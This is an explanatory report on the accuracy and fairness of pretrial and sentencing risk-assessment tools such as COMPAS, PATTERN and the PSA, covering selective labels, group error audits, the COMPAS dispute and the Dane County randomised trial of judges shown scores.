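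Suppose a court releases 100 people from each of two neighbourhoods, and 30 from each commit an offence. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch 15 of the 30 offenders there, but only 6 in the second. A tool trained on these arrests would rate people from the first neighbourhood as two and a half times as risky. A test based on the same kind of arrests would make these mistaken ratings look accurate.

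Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of how well tools predict missed hearings more, because records of missed hearings depend less on policing. But these records still depend on the court, since a judge who sets a new date instead of issuing a warrant makes the same defendants look more reliable. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin recommend also testing tools against convictions, filed charges or people's own reports of offending, especially for serious crimes. If a tool predicts arrests well but convictions badly, the court should find out why before using it.

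Records can miss arrests too. Ten of the 16 larger studies in Fazel and colleagues' review used databases that covered only one state or region, so someone who moved away and was arrested elsewhere would appear not to have been rearrested.

### Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done

A court can see whether a person misses a hearing or is arrested again only if it releases them. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. It matters because judges do not choose at random whom to jail.

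Suppose 200 defendants have identical records and therefore identical scores. The judge jails the 100 who made threats in the courtroom, which the database does not record, and releases the other 100.

| | Defendants | New arrests if released | Can the court see this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| Jailed | 100 | 45 | No |
| All | 200 | 65 | No |

The court would conclude from its own records that people with this score have a 20% risk of a new arrest, but the true figure is 32.5%. If the court then released the jailed group because of their scores, it would expect 20 new arrests and get 45. But if the judge had jailed people for something unrelated to risk, such as an unkempt appearance, releasing them might lead to 20 new arrests or fewer, and the court's records would look the same. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), which develops short checklists for bail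 decisions, also notes that past data alone cannot show what would have happened under a different rule.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information if a court assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each get 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60, and nine of them are arrested again. The lenient judge releases 80, and 17 of them are arrested again. The extra 20 people account for the extra eight arrests, so their risk is about 40%. The calculation works only if the lenient judge would also release the kinds of people the strict judge released. It also gives no information about the 20 whom both judges would jail.

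Another approach is to estimate the hidden outcomes with a statistical model. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) did this for a Virginia tool called the VPRAI. By its estimates, the tool recommended detention for 67.5% of the people who would have failed on release and recommended release for 99.6% of those who would not have. Judges released just over half of the people whom the tool had correctly recommended for release. These figures look too good, because for a two-category tool they imply an AUC of about 0.84, well above the range in the review of pretrial tools. Either ordinary tests greatly understate how well the VPRAI predicts or the model overstates it, and nobody can observe the outcomes that would show which is true.

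### Judges have aims other than reducing risk

A judge may recognise that a defendant is risky and still release them. For example, the judge may know that the defendant is a single mother and decide that jailing her would do more harm than a missed hearing. At sentencing, judges also consider what punishment the offence deserves and whether it will deter others. A researcher who treats every such decision as a failed prediction will underrate the judge. Economists call this the *omitted payoff problem*.

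The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) therefore uses a narrower test in its study of New York City judges. It defines a "systematic prediction mistake" as a decision driven by a wrong estimate of how often a group of defendants will miss court, rather than by the judge's preferences. A judge who is lenient towards 19-year-olds because jail is especially harmful at that age is acting on a preference, while one who is lenient because they underestimate how often 19-year-olds miss court is making a mistake. It is hard for an outsider to tell the two apart, because the judge may also know things about the defendant that are not in the data.

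### Comparing judges with software

The simplest comparisons give people and software the same facts. Lin, Jung and colleagues (*The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 2020) repeated an experiment in which members of the public had predicted reoffending as accurately as algorithms. The researchers got the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms did better on three other sets of data. The gap was especially large when participants, like judges, did not immediately learn whether each prediction was right. However, the participants were not judges, and they read short, tidy descriptions instead of sitting through hearings.

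The best-known study of real judges, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), used bail cases from New York City. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on defendants whom judges had released. The model combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who had received similar cases. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried several assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

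The team then simulated using the model to decide whom to jail. When the number of people jailed stayed the same as under the judges, crime fell by up to 24.7%. When crime stayed the same, the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9%. A city could not get both reductions in full. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, so the first figure does not measure the fall in offences such as burglary.

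Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did, which suggests that inconsistency was part of their problem.

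The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports this figure but misinterprets it as meaning that algorithms are 20% more accurate. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where the judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Replacing all of their decisions gave better results under some policy goals and worse results under others. These findings support software less strongly than the headline figures from Kleinberg and colleagues, but they are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on a single view of what bail is for.

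*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. It analysed 943 hearings in which the judge did not see the tool's recommendation. The judge required cash bail in 25% of them, while the PSA-based recommendation was for cash bail in 36%. The two disagreed in 284 cases, and the recommendation was harsher in 195 of these.

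The judge had released those 195 people without cash bail, so the researchers could see how they behaved. In the other 89 cases, the judge had required bail against the tool's recommendation, so no one knows what those defendants would have done without bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the range in which the answer must lie. They concluded that following the recommendation every time would have misclassified significantly more people than the judge did, for both missed hearings and new violent arrests. The tool's main error was recommending bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

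### Why the studies disagree

Kleinberg and colleagues tested a complex model built from New York's own cases, while the Dane County study tested the PSA, a national points sheet. A court therefore cannot use the New York results as evidence for adopting the PSA, or the Dane County results as evidence against every possible tool.

The thresholds may matter even more. In the simulation that reduced crime, Kleinberg and colleagues kept the number of people in jail the same and changed only which people were jailed. The Dane County recommendation was stricter than the judge's decisions. It came from a local formula that combined the PSA's scores with other considerations, such as how much risk the county would tolerate.

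Suppose a judge in the invented court with 1,000 defendants rates 250 people as high risk and is right about 120 of them. The judge makes 260 mistakes, of which 130 are false positives and 130 are missed arrests. The tool makes 250 mistakes at its higher threshold and 350 at its lower one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the tool does better than the judge at the higher threshold and worse at the lower one. Dane County might have got a better result by loosening its formula without changing the score.

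Judges may also have information that the software lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that a few simple conditions could account for a substantial share of judges' decisions in Harris County, Texas. The researchers then read the files for a sample of decisions they could not explain from the data. Every one involved a data or form error, charges from outside the county, or details of the case that the judge had mentioned but the database lacked. Some decisions that look like judges' mistakes may therefore reflect errors or gaps in the data. This does not excuse the judges in New York who treated very different risks alike, but it is a reason to read some files before blaming the judge.

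None of these comparisons shows that giving a judge a score improves decisions, since the judge may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

### What to check on local data

Fazel and colleagues advise places considering a risk tool for the first time to test it in an independent study as part of introducing it. To do this, court staff can score every eligible defendant for several months without showing judges the scores, then follow the people who were released until their cases end.

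The court should check the inputs before looking at outcomes. Two staff members could separately score the same 100 files, and someone could compare a sample of database entries with the original documents. If the two often disagree about what counts as a missed hearing, the court needs to fix that first.

The study also has to include enough cases of the outcome being predicted. Fazel and colleagues cite guidelines that call for at least 100. If 25% of released people are arrested again, the court needs data on about 400 people. If 2% are arrested for a violent crime, it needs about 5,000, which could take a small county many years to collect. Such a county should combine its data with data from similar counties or leave the violence flag out of its decisions.

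Someone with no stake in the tool should then report:

- the AUC for each outcome, with its margin of error
- the predicted and actual rates at each score
- the false positives and false negatives at the thresholds the court plans to use, as numbers of people
- how many people the court jailed, and how the results change under different assumptions about what they would have done
- how the tool compares with a very simple rule, such as one based only on age and past missed hearings
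- whether the results hold for different groups of defendants

The court should choose its thresholds before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick the ones that make the tool look best. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, which tested the OxRec tool on 1,770 people. They reported an AUC of 0.71 for reoffending within two years, with a margin of error from 0.68 to 0.74, and also examined calibration. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), a local study of the PSA, reports AUCs for missed hearings and new arrests and tests the scores by race and gender.

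If a simple rule predicts as well as the tool, the court has little reason to pay for the tool. If the tool ranks people well but overstates their risk, the court can use its own data to correct the stated percentages, then test the corrected percentages on new cases. If the tool predicts barely better than chance, the court should not show its scores to judges, even with a warning.

A good test result can also go out of date. In 2019, New York's legislature barred judges from setting bail for almost all misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, so the researchers behind the city's tool had to retest it. They made slight adjustments and concluded that its predictions still held. A court's contract with the vendor should require a retest at fixed intervals and whenever the law on release changes.

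## Checking a tool's errors by sex, race and their combination

A risk score can predict well overall but poorly for some groups. If a court releases 900 men and 100 women, a tool can greatly overstate the women's risk with little effect on its overall accuracy figures. A group audit repeats the accuracy tests for each group. The auditors choose the groups and the harms to look for, calculate each group's errors and calibration, and estimate the uncertainty in those figures. Then they look for the cause of any gap and decide what to change.

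### Choosing the groups and the harms

As with thresholds, the court should choose the groups before anyone sees the results. Two sexes and five racial groups make ten combinations, or cells. The auditors should also record where the sex and race labels came from, because a police officer's guess at someone's race may differ from that person's own answer.

The harm from an error depends on how the court uses the score. If a high score leads to twice-weekly check-ins, a false positive can make someone lose shifts at work, while a false negative can leave a victim unprotected. The auditors need the false positive and false negative rates, as well as the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffended. They also compare calibration to see whether a given score means the same risk in each group.

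### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known audit of errors by group examined COMPAS, the commercial tool used in the *Loomis* case. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched county records for new offences over the next two years. It counted both medium and high scores (5 to 10) as high risk. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) or are calculated from its counts.

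| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low-risk.

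Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a score means essentially the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Corbett-Davies (2016) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, and that the rates were also close at the other nine score levels. A judge would therefore not need to know a defendant's race to interpret a 7.

Both sides described the data correctly. ProPublica looked at the scores of people who had not reoffended, while Northpointe looked at who reoffended among people with a given score. ProPublica's figure matters to a defendant who would not reoffend and fears being wrongly labelled, and a judge needs Northpointe's to decide how much weight to give a score.

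However, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year files. They kept too many reoffenders, which inflates the base rates and the PPVs. The error should affect the false positive and false negative rates much less, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

### Why the measures conflict

When two groups have different base rates, arithmetic generally prevents an imperfect tool from giving them the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate all at once.

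Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of *p*, so that *p*N of them reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share of these, 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes *p*N × (1 − FNR) correct flags. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR):

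FPR = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags (40% of all flags) | 200 | 120 |
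| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A perfect tool would escape the conflict because it would have no wrong flags, but no court has one.

The formula also helps explain the Broward County results. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white defendants, the higher base rate alone would have given Black defendants a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45%, partly because COMPAS missed fewer of those who reoffended.

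A court could equalise the false positive rates by using a different threshold for each race. But then Black and white defendants with the same score and about the same chance of reoffending would get different labels. Most courts would find that hard to justify, and in many countries it would probably be unlawful. Raising the threshold for everyone does not close the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be labelled high risk as white defendants who did not reoffend.

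The arithmetic does not show that the gap is fair, because its base rates count recorded arrests, which depend partly on policing. Movva cites a study by Pierson and colleagues, which found that American police were more likely to stop, ticket and arrest Black drivers and searched them on weaker grounds. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the scores would overstate Black defendants' actual offending, despite Northpointe's equal rates of recorded reoffending at each score.

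A court should treat calibration as the minimum, since without it a judge will misread the score for some groups. It should then use the false positive rates to see who is most often wrongly labelled high-risk. If these errors fall mostly on one group, the court can reduce the harm by making its response to the label less burdensome, for instance by using text reminders instead of check-ins.

### How uncertain the figures are

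A group's error rate is an estimate, which can be poor if the group is small. Suppose 40 Black women stayed out of trouble after release, and the tool had rated 10 of them high risk. Their false positive rate is 25%. The usual 95% interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of people), or roughly 12% to 38% here. With 250 false positives among 1,000 such women, the rate would still be 25%, but the interval would narrow to about 22% to 28%.

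If the rate for white men were 15%, the court could not tell from 40 Black women whether the tool treated Black women much worse or slightly better than white men. A report of "no significant difference" would be accurate, but it would not be evidence of equal treatment. This problem is most common with combined groups because each further division leaves fewer people in each group.

The simplest remedy is to combine several years of data. Five years at 40 women a year would narrow the interval to between 19% and 31%, although the law, the police or the tool may have changed over that period. Courts with similar populations can also combine their data, but this could make problems at one badly run court harder to see.

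*Partial pooling* is a statistical method that moves a small group's estimate towards the average of a larger one. Suppose the false positive rate for all women is 15%. The method might in effect add 60 imaginary women with that rate, nine of them false positives. The estimate for the 40 Black women then falls from 25% (10 out of 40) to 19% (19 out of 100). For a group of 1,000 women with a rate of 25%, the same adjustment gives about 24%, because the real women far outnumber the imaginary ones. In practice, the model calculates the size of the adjustment from how much the groups vary.

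The method prevents false alarms, but it can also make a real problem look smaller than it is. The court should therefore publish the original rate alongside the adjusted one.

The reviewers should also read the ten files. If six of the women missed a hearing because they were in hospital or had no childcare, the court has found a fault it can correct, regardless of the interval. For comparison, the reviewers should read the files of some women whom the tool rated correctly, since the same facts may appear there.

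Auditors also need to guard against chance findings. If they make 20 comparisons and the tool treats every group equally, about one comparison will probably still look significant at the usual 95% level. An unexpected gap is a reason to check the next year's data before rebuilding the tool.

### PATTERN, the US federal prison tool

The US federal prison service uses a risk score called PATTERN. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Department of Justice to review the tool every year and publish the results. A false positive can keep someone in prison longer, because eligible people in the two lower risk levels can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days, while other eligible people can earn 10.

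The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. It counts a new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years as reoffending. The table gives the general score's results for eight of the ten groups. The last column compares each group with white people of the same sex who had the same score.

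| Group | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reoffending at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% | 19% | 37% | – |
| Black men | 50% | 41% | 23% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic men | 42% | 23% | 39% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American men | 72% | 41% | 25% | 12.5 points higher |
| White women | 34% | 11% | 64% | – |
| Black women | 27% | 13% | 57% | 7.9 points lower |
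| Hispanic women | 28% | 9% | 69% | 4.4 points lower |
| Native American women | 55% | 11% | 64% | 11.1 points higher |

An audit needs more than one measure. One that checked only false positive rates would probably have missed that PATTERN overstated Black women's risk. Their false positive rate is only two points above white women's, a gap that could be due to chance, but they reoffended much less often than white women with the same scores. Their base rate is also lower. By the formula above, a tool with the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups would have given Black women a false positive rate of about 8%.

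Black men and Native American men have the same false positive rate of 41%, but compared with white men, PATTERN overstates the risk of Black men and understates that of Native American men. The direction of the error can also change with the outcome being predicted. On the separate score for violent reoffending, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a violent arrest than white men with the same score, so lowering every score for Black men would have made the violence score less accurate.

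The figures for Asian women, whom the table omits, are nearly meaningless. The general score put 11 of the 96 women in the two higher risk levels, and ten of those 11 reoffended, a PPV of 91% with an interval from roughly 62% to 98%. On the violent score, their false negative rate was 100%, because only one woman had a violent arrest and the tool missed her. The National Institute of Justice marks results like these as uncertain, a practice worth copying.

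These problems have lasted for years. The overstatement for Black women grew from 6.9 points in the previous review to 7.9. It also grew for Black men but shrank for Hispanic men. In January 2026, *Federal Prisons*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), still listed the August 2024 review as the latest. Officials told the GAO that they had not found an ideal solution.

However, a tool need not overstate Black people's risk. A study of about 34,000 federal offenders found that the same score on another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white people.

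### Telling the tool's bias from the inequality it reflects

Auditors who find a gap need to know whether the tool created it or accurately recorded an inequality that exists outside the tool. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, adopt a scheme by the mathematician Paola Lopez that uses two questions to distinguish these cases. Do the data differ systematically from what they are supposed to measure? If so, does the difference result from a structural inequality?

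Fahimi and colleagues apply the scheme to hiring and credit, but it also suits courts:

| Type of bias | Court example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: the data are wrong, but not because of inequality | A software update records postponed hearings as missed ones | Correct the records |
| Socio-technical: the data are wrong because of inequality | Police arrest people in one neighbourhood more often for the same conduct | Change the outcome or inputs, and allow legal challenges |
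| Societal: the data are right, and the situation they describe is unjust | Mothers miss more hearings because the court has no childcare | Provide childcare |

In the childcare example, a court that only adjusted the scores would make the figures look more equal, but the mothers would keep missing hearings. Lopez argues that an accurate prediction of this kind can still be useful as a diagnosis, as long as nobody uses it to give the disadvantaged group less.

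Real gaps often have several causes. Fahimi and colleagues accept that the line between the last two types is not always clear, and the National Institute of Justice says it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a group difference is genuine or a product of systemic bias. One partial test is to check each group's results against convictions as well as arrests. If a tool overstates one group's risk of conviction much more than its risk of arrest, many of that group's arrests may have been weak. Federal officials have been exploring reconviction data for PATTERN, but the GAO reported that it was too soon to know whether they could use it.

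Release decisions can also create a misleading gap. Movva cites research by Arnold and colleagues in which released white defendants were more likely to offend or miss court than released Black defendants, a sign that judges had been more willing to release white people. If judges release only the safest Black defendants, a tool will seem to overstate Black defendants' risk even when it is right about the whole group. Courts should therefore report release rates for each combination of sex and race. PATTERN's reviews largely avoid this problem because they follow people who have left prison, most of them at the end of a sentence.

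### Proxies for sex, race and poverty

A *proxy* is an input that partly stands in for something else, such as a postcode for race. Removing race or sex from a tool does not remove their proxies. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe's formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job. Kraft-Buchman argues that such inputs can penalise women for their social roles. For example, a woman who left work for three years to raise children could have the same employment gap as a man who was repeatedly dismissed. The gap might predict reoffending for him and not for her, but the tool would raise both scores.

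The court can test a suspected proxy by asking the vendor to run the tool with and without it. *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) made this kind of comparison with neighbourhood data in Broward County. Adding the data barely improved the predictions but substantially widened the gaps in scores and false positive rates by race and economic status. A tool should not use an input with these effects.

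Age is a harder case because it usually predicts reoffending well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in American criminal data, Black defendants also tend to be younger than white defendants. On PATTERN's general score, Black men averaged 13 points more than white men. Based on the tool's published point values, an estimated four or so of those points come from age and nearly seven from criminal history. Removing both inputs would close most of the gap, but it would probably also make the tool much worse at distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

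For such inputs, the court can ask for a less harmful version, such as one that counts convictions instead of arrests or ignores old minor offences. It can then check how much accuracy the tool loses.

Some inputs reflect the institution more than the person. PATTERN takes up to 12 points off a man's general score for completing prison programmes. The GAO read the files of 16 people in prison and found that ten had spent more than two years on a waiting list for at least one programme. Someone on a waiting list may keep a higher score because the prison is short of teachers.

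### Whether a tool should use sex

Sex is the clearest example of how leaving a characteristic out of a risk tool can harm the group the omission was meant to protect. ProPublica reported that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men with a high COMPAS score in Broward County reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a version for women, but the county did not use it. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, reanalysed the data and found that women were less likely than men to be arrested again at every level of predicted risk.

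Melissa Hamilton of the University of Surrey studied 6,172 people from the same county. Research Outreach's *Justice served?* (2019), an article her team approved, reports that about 25% of women rated high-risk on the violent reoffending scale reoffended, compared with 52% of men with that rating. Hamilton suggests that the tool's developers used mostly male samples and left out factors that matter more for women, such as trauma and past sexual victimisation. These three analyses use largely the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent datasets would be.

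Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp tested the PCRA, which leaves out sex, on 14,310 federal offenders. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, 37% of women and 52% of men with a "moderate" score had a new arrest. The PCRA ranked offenders of each sex well by risk, so the problem was how much risk people attached to each score. The researchers propose interpreting the scores separately for women and men.

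The legal objection is that the state should not treat people differently because of their sex, even when the statistics are accurate. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, although state figures showed that young men were arrested for drink-driving more often. A man could make a similar complaint about a sex-specific risk score, since he can't change his sex and is not responsible for what other men do. A Jotwell review of a paper by the legal scholar Hellman mentions considerations for judging such rules, including how closely a rule fits the state's goals, whether it worsens stereotypes and whether it reflects real differences between the sexes. A sex-specific score fits the state's goals well, but it could reinforce the stereotype that men are dangerous.

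Feminists disagree about the remedy. Some, like Kraft-Buchman, want tools to exclude gender, while others want tools designed for women from the start. *On Behalf of Women Offenders* (2012) notes that researchers built the early assessments largely on male samples. Most later studies found that the assessments also worked for women, but by then it was too late to add the needs that specialists in women's offending considered most relevant.

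In a passage quoted in the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *Women offenders*, the sociologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat criticises assessments that consider only the parts of a woman's life that predict reoffending. On this view, a perfectly calibrated score for women could still leave out the violence or poverty behind a woman's offence. This is a good reason not to let a score guide what help someone gets, but it does not make an inflated score any better for women.

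Where the law allows it, a court should use sex to interpret the scores. Men reoffend at a higher rate, so ignoring sex overstates women's risk. Skeem and colleagues cite an argument by Frase and others that it may be fair to give women lighter sanctions for their lower risk, provided that men's sanctions stay proportionate to their own offences and records. This may partly address the man's complaint, because the court would lower its estimate of women's risk without using a man's sex to justify a heavier restriction.

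A tool that takes sex into account still needs an audit. PATTERN has separate points and cut-offs for women and men, but it still overstates Black women's risk. A sex-specific tool also needs a rule for people who are neither male nor female, or whose documents do not match their gender. For them, the court could calculate both versions and use the lower result.

### Deciding what to change

The right change depends on the cause and on what the court can control. If the records are wrong, the court should correct them and repeat the audit. If a proxy adds little accuracy, the vendor should remove it. If the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, the court can correct the percentages for each group, as long as the law allows it to use the characteristic involved.

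Changing a tool's cut-offs can reduce the number of people it harms, but it can't correct the tool's predictions. The US Attorney General changed PATTERN's cut-offs in 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact. People of different races with the same score still had different reoffending rates, because moving a cut-off changes only the label attached to a score.

If nobody can find the cause, the court can limit how it uses the score. A score that overstates Black women's risk by eight points could still help staff decide whom to phone before a hearing, since an unnecessary call does little harm. The court should not use that score to impose electronic monitoring. It should also give the vendor a deadline to fix the score, and stop using it if the vendor misses the deadline. PATTERN's reviewers have reported the same kind of racial gap in successive reviews, and the prison service has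 kept using the tool.

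## What judges do when they are shown a risk score

Even an accurate and fair risk score can only affect a case through the judge who reads it. A court therefore needs to know whether judges still decide for themselves and whether their decisions improve. One does not guarantee the other, because a judge who rejects half of a tool's recommendations is still deciding but may be rejecting the good ones.

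### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of the PSA at first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for all of them. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. In odd-numbered cases, the judge got no printout. Only the clerk knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

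In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence lawyer also described the arrested person's job, family and time in the area. The judge then chose between a *signature bond*, a written promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free.

The analyses cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues.

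| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 70% of the time without having seen it, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a tool influences anyone. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the PSA, but the rate from the trial's own counts is 75.5%.) The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. This is equivalent to moving the judge towards the recommendation in one hearing out of 18.

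Showing the judge the PSA printout hardly changed how many people had to pay cash bail, but it did change which people had to pay. Even when the judge could see that the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge still chose a signature bond in nearly half of the cases.

These changes did not make the decisions measurably better. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in mistakes about missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests, either overall or by sex or race.

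### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A judge can make two kinds of mistake here. One is to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, which the records show. The other is to demand cash bail from someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest without it, which nobody can observe. The researchers therefore measure only the change in these unobserved mistakes.

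Imai and colleagues found that 52.4% of people got a signature bond and had no new arrest when the judge did not have the PSA, compared with 53.1% when the judge did. Because the numbering made the two groups alike, the share of people who would have no new arrest on a signature bond should be the same in both. If that share is 70%, then 17.6% of people faced needless cash bail without the PSA and 16.9% with it. If it is 75%, the figures are 22.6% and 21.9%. Either way, needless cash bail fell by 0.7 points.

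The visible mistakes, signature bonds followed by a new arrest, fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Counting both kinds of mistake, that makes 1.7 fewer per 100 cases. The same calculation gives 0.8 more mistakes per 100 cases for missed hearings and 2.0 more for arrests for violent crimes. Simple comparisons like these have margins of error of five to seven points, so all three results are consistent with no effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated records and adjusted for the facts of each case, which should give more precise estimates, but they could still have missed a small benefit or harm.

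The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined the decision, but staff had calculated its recommendation for everyone. For cases where it recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, the researchers tried the assumptions most favorable to the PSA and then the least favorable, which produced the range of possible mistakes described earlier. Having two groups narrowed the range, because for each type of case the researchers could use the group in which they observed more outcomes.

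Whether the judge or the PSA did better depends on how much weight each mistake gets. For violent arrests, the judge was clearly better if needless cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a signature bond followed by such an arrest. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly better only if needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a signature bond followed by a missed hearing. The result for missed hearings is therefore uncertain if the two mistakes count equally, although the paper's introduction calls it significant. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

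One limitation is that the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. A judge who sees the PSA at every other hearing may learn how it works and apply the same reasoning at the others, which would make the printout's effect look smaller than it is. Imai and colleagues found no sign that one case affected another, but gradual learning would be hard to detect.

### Women and men in the trial

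Imai and colleagues also found tentative evidence that the PSA affected women and men differently. It seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men who were likely to have a new violent arrest. If so, it helped the judge distinguish riskier defendants from safer ones only among men. It would also have widened an existing gap, since the judge already demanded cash bail more often from men than from women of similar estimated risk. The researchers found no clear difference by race.

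The counts for each combination of sex and race suggest a narrower pattern.

| Required to pay cash bail | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 17 of 81 (21%) | 6 of 73 (8%) |
| White women | 24 of 115 (21%) | 27 of 131 (21%) |
| Non-white men | 105 of 366 (29%) | 110 of 368 (30%) |
| White men | 92 of 381 (24%) | 100 of 376 (27%) |

The whole reduction for women came from non-white women, which an average for all women would hide. But the difference amounts to about a dozen people, and Imai and colleagues did not estimate separate effects for white and non-white women because there were too few women. The pattern may be due to chance, so it needs checking against the rest of the trial's cases.

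The finding about women and men also relied on the strong assumption that the data included everything relevant the judge knew. The researchers needed this assumption to sort people by how they would behave under each decision, but the data did not include jobs or family ties. When the researchers tested how much such gaps might matter, the results were broadly similar, but those for women became much less certain.

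Ben-Michael and colleagues' later analysis avoids this assumption. It found no significant change in mistakes for either sex, so the trial can't be cited as evidence that the PSA made decisions about women or men more accurate. Judges may still have treated women more leniently. A more lenient judge could give signature bonds to more women who behave well and to more who do not, leaving the total number of mistakes the same.

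### Overrides at sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The legislature wanted courts to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and the score was meant to identify those with the lowest risk. If a person scored below a cut-off, the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked on the judge's form, under the usual sentencing range.

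Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose risk scores fell just below and just above the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. The two groups were almost identical except for the recommendation. Those with the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet fewer than half of all people recommended for an alternative got one. Prosecutors share responsibility for this, because most cases end in guilty pleas and the score is available during plea negotiations.

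The researchers also compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after its introduction. Sentences became shorter for low scorers and longer for high scorers, while overall incarceration stayed the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if judges had become better at identifying dangerous people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

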